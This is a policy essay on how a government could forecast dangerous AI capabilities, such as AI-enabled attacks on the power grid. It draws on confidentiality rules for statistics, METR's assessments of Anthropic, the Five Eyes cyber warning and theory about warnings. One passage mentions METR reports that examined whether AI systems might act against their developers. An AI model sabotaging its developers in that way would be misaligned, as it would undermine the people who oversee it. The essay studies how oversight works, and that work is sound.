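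A statistical office is good at collecting the same figures from many companies for decades, keeping individual answers confidential, and publishing on a fixed schedule. Companies might report more honestly to an office that has no power to punish them. But statisticians would need help to judge whether two hacking tests measure the same thing, and confidentiality rules could stop them from telling the ministry which developer was pulling ahead.

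Whichever body takes on warning assessment should have some staff who do nothing else. Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that analysts handling each day's reports have little time to study months of evidence in depth. From 1950 to 1975 an American interagency group called the Watch Committee met at least weekly to assess signs of attack, and for most of that time it had full-time researchers. According to Davis's paper, the CIA's guidance was instead that "every analyst is a warning analyst". That spreads the responsibility widely, but in an AI testing institute urgent evaluations would probably always come before warning work.

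A testing institute is the best place for a small warning team, because the hardest judgements are about what the test results mean. A statistical office could maintain the data series, and intelligence officers on loan could add foreign evidence. The team should score all of its forecasts and publish some of them. Grabo estimated that conditions are normal about 95% of the time, so a team that reported "no change" every month could look accurate for years without examining any evidence.

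## Confidentiality, missing reporters and distorted figures

A warning team could improve its forecasts by publishing its data, since outsiders could then find its mistakes. But there are so few frontier developers that even an industry total can reveal one company's secrets.

### Why a total doesn't hide a few companies

Statistical offices usually keep companies' figures confidential by publishing only totals. Nobody can work out one bakery's sales from the total for 10,000 bakeries, but a total for a few companies can reveal roughly what one of them reported. Suppose only three companies train large models, and they used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute last year. If the office publishes the total of 100, the second company can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other two used 70 between them. It then knows that the largest used at most 70 units, which is only 10 more than the true figure.

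Many offices use the p-percent rule to decide whether such an estimate is too close. They withhold a total if:

(total − largest − second largest) / largest < p / 100

In the example, the left side is 10/60, or 16.7%, so an office with a 20% rule would withhold the total. *Producing Safe Tables* explains that the rule uses the second-largest company's figure because contributors to a total can estimate one another's figures better than an outsider can, and the worst case is the second largest estimating the largest.

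Other offices withhold a total if a few companies dominate it. According to the same guide, a common choice is to withhold it when the top three account for more than 70%. The two rules can disagree:

| Compute used by each developer | 20% p-percent rule | Top three above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | Withhold (16.7%) | Withhold (100%) |
| 50, 25, 15, 7, 3 | Publish (50%) | Withhold (90%) |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | Publish (150%) | Withhold (75%) |
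| 20 each | Publish (300%) | Publish (60%) |

With five developers, the top three always have at least 60% of the total, so the second rule allows publication only if the companies are nearly the same size.

AI developers also know more about one another than either rule allows for, because they read each other's stock-market filings and hire each other's staff. If the second company learned from a filing that the smallest had used about 10 units, it could calculate the largest company's 60 units almost exactly.

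The office could publish altered figures instead. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, part of a handbook on protecting statistics, mentions this as an alternative to withholding them. For example, the office could multiply each company's compute by a secret random number between 0.8 and 1.2. If it drew a new number every year, true fourfold growth could look like anything from 2.7-fold to sixfold. Using the same number for a company every year would hide the level of its compute but leave its growth rate exact, which suits forecasters. But if one of the company's true figures ever leaked, rivals could work out its secret number and uncover the whole series.

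Publishing a range is safer, such as "the largest training runs grew between threefold and fivefold". The office could also ask for permission, since some American agencies will publish a dominant company's figure if the company agrees in writing. These limits apply to publication, so a warning team with legal access to the filings could still use the exact numbers, but outsiders would be able to check less of its work.

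### Evidence that only the assessor saw

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 tested how well that trust works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The information Anthropic shared, according to METR's list as quoted by Mowshowitz, included pretraining and reinforcement-learning metrics, the compute used for each, scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. The grid ministry's analysts would want almost everything on that list.

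Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing secrets. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

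The missing evidence matters because the public benchmark data support different estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress that used to take three years would take 19 months at the higher rate and 26 at the lower one.

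A British parliamentary committee then tried to get the full report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. The company replied on 4 December that the material was too sensitive to share, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in a letter with the same title).

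Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. This distinction is fair, and would apply even more strongly to a warning team with vetted staff and secure computers. But Anthropic shared the evidence with METR voluntarily, and a government that relies on voluntary access can be refused. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company instead.

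Earlier assessments had fewer problems with secrecy. When Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted. Both reports examined whether AI systems might act against their developers. But to assess the pace of research, METR had to look at how Anthropic improves its models, which is what rivals most want to know. Companies will therefore probably redact evidence useful for forecasting more heavily than evidence about safety.

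An independent reviewer could limit how much developers redact. *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing" by both sides early in a copyright case. The judge denied every pending request for secrecy, then let the parties try again with narrower redactions. A government could give a reviewer similar power over assessments like METR's.

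### What the law allows governments to collect and pool

Companies may worry that competitors will get their filings through freedom-of-information requests. American law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from these requests. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), an agency can withhold such information without showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. British law has similar exemptions, but officials must weigh the public interest before withholding information solely because its release would harm a company commercially.

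A government that promises to keep information secret may find it hard to publish it later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets that the government had promised to protect, but not for disclosing data that the company had submitted knowing officials might release them. A law on AI filings should therefore specify from the start which figures officials may publish, and when.

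The Paperwork Reduction Act could slow the collection of disclosures. A federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The regulations presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches ten, so the requirement could apply even if the agency asked only five developers. Approval normally requires 60 days of public comment followed by another 30, and it expires within three years. Adding a new hacking test could therefore take several months, unless Congress exempted the filings or the original approval allowed for new tests.

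Antitrust law is a bigger problem for companies that pool data themselves than for those that each report to a government, because competitors who see one another's plans can use them to coordinate. Until they withdrew the guidance in 2023, American antitrust agencies told healthcare providers that a survey of prices or costs was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were over three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. An industry of three companies with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would have failed both the five-contributor minimum and the 25% limit. If developers want to make joint forecasts, as the EU's Code of Practice allows, they should send their data to an independent body that shows them only the result.

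### The danger of keeping secrets in one place

A thief would gain more from the warning team's files than from any one developer's, because the team's files would show which company's approach was working best. METR, which also holds several companies' secrets, limits what each employee can see. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output.

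METR also warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. A warning team's published forecasts could leak information in the same way. If the team raised the chance of a near-term grid attack from 25% to 57% a week after one company filed, rivals would guess that the company had made a breakthrough. Publishing on fixed dates, after several companies had filed, would make the source harder to identify.

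Staff can also take secrets with them to a new job. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, concerns Matt Clifford, who had taken a role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The letter doesn't allege a leak, but asks what prevents commercially valuable information from being shared. A warning team that borrowed experts from industry would need safeguards too. It could make staff wait before joining a developer, but that would deter some of the people it most needs.

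A leak could also speed up the race between developers. Learning a rival's training technique would help a company directly, while learning that the rival scored 20 points higher might only persuade it to cut its testing short to catch up. The team should therefore routinely collect test scores and figures on computing power, but examine techniques only when it can't otherwise explain a result, and preferably on the developer's premises.

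### Developers that file nothing

Foreign developers and those that release open-weight models may have no duty to file. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier, using a different method, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average.

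These lags let the ministry use domestic filings to forecast the capabilities of models that nobody reports. Suppose the ministry forecasts from the filings that an American model will reach the worrying level on the simulated grid attack in January 2029. With a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight model would reach it between April and August.

If the ministry worries most about open-weight models, the lag also gives it more time. If the first model is forecast to arrive in two and a half years, an open-weight version would arrive in 2.75 to 3.1 years, so the ministry would get its three years only at the upper end of that range.

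The estimates compare public models, so open-weight models are further behind the models developers use internally. If developers use their models for four months before release, a lag of three to seven months becomes seven to 11 months. An average lag can also be misleading, because a foreign developer might concentrate on hacking and match the best models at it while trailing in everything else. If a foreign company took the overall lead, domestic filings would give dates that were too late.

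The ministry can check for this cheaply by running its own tests on each major open-weight model when it comes out. A drop in the lag on hacking tests from seven months to three within a year would be a warning in itself. These tests wouldn't reveal models that foreign companies keep private, so the ministry would still depend on intelligence agencies for those.

A developer that stops filing can distort the measured industry trend. Suppose five developers used 100 units of compute last year, and the four that still file used 160 this year. Compute seems to have grown 1.6-fold. But if those four used only 70 of last year's units, their compute grew about 2.3-fold. The team should calculate growth from companies that filed in both years, and report how much of the industry those companies cover.

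Even companies that file disclosures may not be asked the most useful questions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the American research centre CSET, found that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The new transparency laws don't focus on this automation.

### Honest errors, new methods and flattering figures

Some figures are wrong by mistake. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated only a twofold speedup in the company's progress. The staff may well have believed their answers, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and faster individuals don't speed up a company by the same amount.

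Poorly designed surveys make this worse. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, question wording and how finely it divided the possible answers. A government could fix much of this by writing the questions itself.

Vague definitions make it easier for a company to present its figures favorably. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain without making clear what it meant. Staff might be writing code four times as fast, or the company might be getting a year's research results in three months. The second would affect a forecast far more.

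A company can also choose accurate words that hide how close it is to a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

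METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But an analyst who recorded only "below two" would have missed most of what the company knew, so filings should include a number and a range.

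A warning team can look for different signs of each problem:

| Cause | Example | Likely sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Staff miscount the hours their chips ran | Errors in both directions | Check records; correct old figures |
| New method | The company gives its model better tools during tests | A jump on the date of the change | Report old and new methods side by side for a year |
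| Strategic reporting | The company stops running a test its model may soon pass | Missing results, or many figures just below a threshold | Audit; require the test |

With only about twenty filings, these signs will often be unclear. Three figures just below a threshold could be a coincidence.

Distortion also matters more for some figures than others. If a company reported its compute honestly in the first year but understated it by 30% two years later, true growth of fourfold a year would look like 3.3-fold. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, the forecast date for a hundredfold increase in effective compute would be only about a month late. But if the company quietly stopped running simulated grid attacks, the ministry would lose its most direct evidence. Avoided tests, an old worry of Mulani and Whittlestone's, therefore deserve more attention than false compute figures.

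### Ways to check the figures

If every developer had to run the same tests, none could choose only the tests that suited it. But developers would soon start training for them. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 70% on the published tasks, but only from 50% to 55% on similar hidden tasks. About 15 of the 20 points gained on the published tasks then come from training for the test. A government would need to keep some tasks secret, run those itself, and replace them as they leaked or became too easy. The same remedy would help with pretraining loss, which developers can also manipulate.

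Outside auditors who work inside a company can check how it produced its figures. METR has tried this with several companies at once. According to METR's explanation, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published but had no editorial control. METR (2025) planned to combine such assessments into regular, industry-wide public reports. A warning team could pool forecasting data in the same way.

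Staffing would not be a serious obstacle. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so six full-time people could assess five developers twice a year at that rate. Access is the harder problem, because Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and an auditor who sees only what a company chooses to show can't rule out deception. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from developers but accepts access and free use of their models. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for future access has a reason to be lenient. Public funding and a legal right to see records would remove much of that pressure.

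Secure computing can protect the data during analysis. In one arrangement, the data stay on the company's computers, and the government's analysts send in approved calculations and receive only the answers. Companies can also calculate a total together without showing anyone their own figures. Each splits its number into random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
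|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's figure | 20 | 80 | −40 | 60 |
| Company B's figure | 45 | −50 | 35 | 30 |
| Company C's figure | −15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Sum that each company announces | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure pay gaps without revealing their payrolls. It doesn't solve the original problem for AI developers, because company B can still subtract its 30 from the total. The calculation should instead give a less revealing answer, such as whether the total has at least doubled since last year. A company could also enter a false number undetected, so the calculation works best when auditors check the inputs.

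Employees may notice distortions that auditors miss. California's law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects some staff who report violations or serious dangers. A forecaster would also want to hear about lesser problems, such as a team changing its definition of a successful test. If few people knew about the change, the company could easily guess who reported it. Staff who own shares also have money at stake. A confidential channel is worth having, but the warning team shouldn't treat a lack of reports as proof that the figures are right.

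Companies would have less reason to distort their figures if regulators couldn't use those figures. In October 2026, METR's researchers were in their last week at Anthropic when the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). If METR had been required to give its notes to the commission, Anthropic might have shown the researchers much less.

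American statistical agencies already have a suitable law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. Nobody may use data collected under it for regulation or law enforcement, and an official who deliberately discloses the data can face five years in prison. Companies still have some reason to doubt such promises, because during the Second World War Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans living in Washington, DC.

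A strict separation could also be dangerous. If a statistician learned that one company's model could already cause a regional blackout, the law might forbid them from telling the regulator. The simplest solution is to have companies report imminent dangers separately to the regulator, under its own powers, while the statisticians keep the long-term series. Companies would then send some results to both offices. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that redundant requests may reduce the quantity and quality of the information companies share, so the two offices should at least accept the same test results in the same format.

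## When a forecast would change a government decision

A warning team could spend years improving its data without changing any government decision. In the grid example, the same three signs gave a probability of 25% or 75%, depending on whether they shared a cause. Finding out which figure is right takes time and money, and is worth doing only if the minister would act differently at 75% than at 25%.

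### Comparing the cost of acting with the loss

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain it by influencing decisions. Someone can pay a cost C for precautions, or risk a loss L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so precautions are worth buying when that exceeds C:

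act if p > C / L

The rule assumes that the precautions work. If they prevent only part of the loss, L is that part.

Suppose backup generators for hospitals and water plants would cost $2 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm in a blackout. Replacing the grid's vulnerable equipment would cost $10 billion and prevent a further $20 billion.

| Measure | Worth buying above | Estimate | Cost of acting | Average cost of not acting | Better choice |
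|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 10% | 25% | $2 billion | $5 billion | Act |
| Generators | 10% | 75% | $2 billion | $15 billion | Act |
| New equipment | 50% | 25% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| New equipment | 50% | 75% | $10 billion | $15 billion | Act |

The ministry should buy the generators at either estimate, so the better forecast would not change that decision. But whether it should buy the new equipment depends on the forecast.

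The ministry can also work out what better data is worth. Suppose its current estimate is 40%, and fuller filings would have a 30% chance of raising it to 75% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 25%. Without the filings, the ministry wouldn't replace the equipment, and its expected cost would be $8 billion. With them, it would replace the equipment only if the estimate rose, and its expected cost would be 0.3 × $10 billion + 0.7 × $5 billion, or $6.5 billion. The filings are therefore worth $1.5 billion for the equipment decision and nothing for the generator decision. A perfect forecast would be worth $4 billion for the equipment decision.

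The Australian weather research centre CAWCR explains that a forecasting system is worth most when the ratio of cost to loss equals the event's usual frequency. For the ministry, a forecast is therefore most useful for measures whose threshold is close to its current estimate. These tend to be expensive, because cheap preparation makes sense even at low probabilities. But if the equipment cost $19 billion, the ministry would need a probability above 95%, and neither estimate would justify buying it, so the forecast wouldn't change the decision.

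The team should also report a probability instead of a yes or no, since different measures are worth taking at different probabilities. Palmer and Richardson compared both kinds of forecast for days with more than 5 mm of rain in Europe in summer 2014. The probabilities were more valuable at every ratio of a precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent. People whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to that loss would have done better going by how often such days usually occurred than by the yes-or-no forecast.

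However, people may stop responding after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* points out that if forecasters warn whenever the probability reaches 10%, up to 90% of their warnings could be false alarms. In the paper's simplest model, people comply more often when forecasters warn only at higher probabilities. This makes the best threshold for very cheap precautions about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings. With a single threshold that high, the hospitals would not get generators at a forecast probability of 25%. The ministry could instead set a threshold for each measure in advance, and describe the generators as insurance rather than as a prediction of an attack.

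### Whether the warning arrives in time

A correct warning is no use for a measure that the government can't finish before the capability arrives. The condition is:

lead time > time to decide + time to carry out the response

Lead time starts only when the warning is usable, so delays in reporting and analysis shorten it. Suppose progress has just sped up, and analysts want three readings at the new rate and a month to study them before they trust it. The grid attack is five doublings of the time horizon away, so at METR's fastest estimate of 89 days per doubling, the capability would arrive in 14.6 months.

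| Reporting | Average wait for first reading | Two more readings | Analysis | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 6 months | 1 month | 6.1 months |
| Monthly | 0.5 months | 2 months | 1 month | 11.1 months |
| Continuous, read weekly | 0.1 months | 0.5 months | 1 month | 13.0 months |

If the ministry needed two months to decide to disconnect substations from outside networks and eight months to do it, it would need ten months' warning. Monthly reports would give just enough, but quarterly reports would not. Continuous reporting would add only about two months. No reporting schedule would give the three years needed to replace the equipment.

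Continuous reporting helps less with figures that exist only for finished models. If five developers each train two large models a year, together they finish one about every five weeks, so three new models take nearly four months, however quickly the companies report them. Weekly reports are more useful for figures that change weekly, such as how a company divides its compute. A model's test scores also change quickly during training, but three scores from one training run provide little more evidence than one.

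Officials who insist on high confidence give up lead time that they could keep by acting on weaker evidence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* associates unambiguous warning with high-confidence assessments, and ambiguous warning with moderate-confidence and some low-confidence ones. Waiting can also raise the probability needed to justify a measure, because a late measure prevents less harm. If the new equipment came so late that it prevented only $10 billion of the loss, it would save no more than it cost, and it wouldn't be worth buying even if the loss were certain to happen without it.

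The ministry could partly avoid this by paying now for engineering designs and a place in the manufacturer's queue. That would cost little and might cut the replacement time from three years to two.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Governments have already publicly warned about AI and cyberattacks. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and said "the timeline is not years, it is months". *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's agency, attributed the shift to AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

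Some journalists reported a more definite prediction. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the alliance expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away* that dangerous models were months from public availability. The agencies' own text doesn't mention public release, and it contains no probability, number of months or test for deciding whether the change has happened.

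The agencies cited no evidence. Reuters called the statement "light on details", and CyberScoop noted that it didn't specifically cite classified sources. The agencies could have used public trends. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models' abilities continue a long-term trend, and cites Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of software-engineering scores. The same researchers' hacking forecast was too low, which supports the agencies' view that models would beat expectations.

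Much of the government action that reporters connected with the warning came before it. About a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued new rules for fixing software flaws in federal systems. CyberScoop reports that agencies had to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but had 180 days to start meeting all the deadlines. Even this urgent order allowed about six months for full compliance, so a warning of "months" can leave little time to act.

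The Trump administration had also barred Anthropic from selling its Mythos and Fable models abroad, according to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI's threat to cybersecurity*. CyberScoop reports that older Claude models and open Chinese models already had the capabilities that prompted the controls on Fable 5. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' outputs, on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). It is hard to show that the June statement caused any of these steps.

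The prediction seems to have been right about the direction of change. In August the security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers, including state-backed groups from China and North Korea, were using AI to exploit flaws rapidly, according to OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026). But CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Some of the threat also predated the warning, since Anthropic had disrupted an AI-assisted espionage campaign in November 2025.

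A consistent count of serious attacks would be better evidence. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) provides a baseline, since Britain's rate had stayed fairly steady for months before the warning. A later count by the same method could show whether attacks had increased, but not whether AI was responsible. The journalists' version of the forecast is only now reaching its predicted date. If open models trail the leaders by six to eight months, as CyberScoop estimates, they should match the leading models of June 2026 between December and February.

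The vagueness mattered little for most of the agencies' advice. Patching faster, limiting access and rehearsing for incidents make sense even if the probability of an AI attack is low, and the agencies acknowledged that these actions were not new. But they also urged companies to deal with outdated systems, and doing so can cost a grid operator billions. An operator deciding whether to spend that much needed a probability and a date range for an AI attack.

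### Leaders who hear a warning and do nothing

Better forecasts may not help if leaders ignore them. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that major failures of attack warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, and that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies could fix this, because evidence stays ambiguous and remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate either take time leaders don't have or create new problems. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941 but thought he could avert it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

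False alarms make leaders harder to persuade. In 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than in October, when the attack came. Betts reports that the chief of staff lost so much credibility by being wrong in May that he could not win the argument in October.

A good forecasting record can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and was wrong only twice, about the two world wars.

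Betts also notes that a successful warning can look like a mistake, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. The ministry can still find out whether the forecast was right, even if nobody attacks, by testing new models on a replica of the grid while protecting the real one.

The political scientist Erik Dahl puts more of the blame on the warnings. According to Burkett (2017), who reviewed Dahl's book for the CIA's journal, Dahl argues that a general warning was not enough before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that intelligence agencies lacked information specific enough for leaders to act on. Burkett objects that Dahl sets a very high standard, since he counts it as an intelligence failure even when leaders reject a correct warning.

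Dahl's argument is a problem for the ministry, which can get only a general warning three years ahead. But how specific a warning must be depends on the response. Police trying to stop a hijacking need to know who will attempt it and when, whereas engineers replacing grid equipment mainly need to know which equipment an AI system could attack. The engineers can get this from a forecast if developers and testers report which systems their models have broken into.

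In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) grades warnings separately on analysis, communication and leaders' response, instead of judging each warning a success or a failure. By these criteria, the Five Eyes agencies communicated well but gave too little analysis for anyone to check. Leaders' response is hard to grade because governments were already acting.

Betts's argument is a strong reason to doubt that better data alone will change decisions, but it applies less to a government that agrees in advance which forecasts it will act on. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends making it less politically damaging to act on a warning that proves too cautious. Agreed thresholds could do this, because a minister who bought generators when the forecast reached 25% could defend the purchase even if no attack came. The minister could still abandon the thresholds when the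 money had to be spent, and Betts expected that reforms meant to prevent failures would weaken over time.

### Acting while restraint is still possible

For some measures, the deadline is when the government loses the power to carry them out. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that governments should track capabilities so that they can restrain AI development before then.

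Barnett argues that governments need warning before anyone trains a dangerous model, or one that could help build it by automating AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the top open models fit into about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Besides compulsory reporting, Barnett suggests interviews with developers' staff and permanent on-site inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.

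More efficient algorithms also limit the time a government has to act. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, one chip could train an equally capable model just as quickly after about ten and a half years at the slow rate, or under three years at the fast one. A government couldn't tell from compute filings alone which deadline it faced.

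Restraint may also cause larger losses as businesses come to depend on AI and developers gain political influence. If the loss it caused doubled from 5 to 10 while the loss it prevented stayed at 20, the probability needed to justify restraint would rise from 25% to 50%. A government that waited for better evidence might then need stronger evidence than before.

Barnett accepts that nobody can see the points of no return in advance and that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and he concludes that governments should act early. But if they should act regardless of the data, they don't need a forecast. This objection largely holds for steps with few downsides, such as keeping records of where chips are. It holds much less for stopping large training runs worldwide, which would have such large downsides that the decision could well depend on the probability of disaster.

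Barnett describes the burden of his near-term proposals as relatively small, but some of it would fall on people who pose little danger. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so they would have to rent computing power instead. Governments could start with reporting and chip records, and wait for stronger evidence before restricting buyers.

Restraint would also require rival governments to cooperate, and one country's confidential forecast may not persuade another. Barnett proposes that the United States and China exchange information about where major data centres are and what companies' internal models can do. Each could then check part of the other's case before deciding whether to stop.
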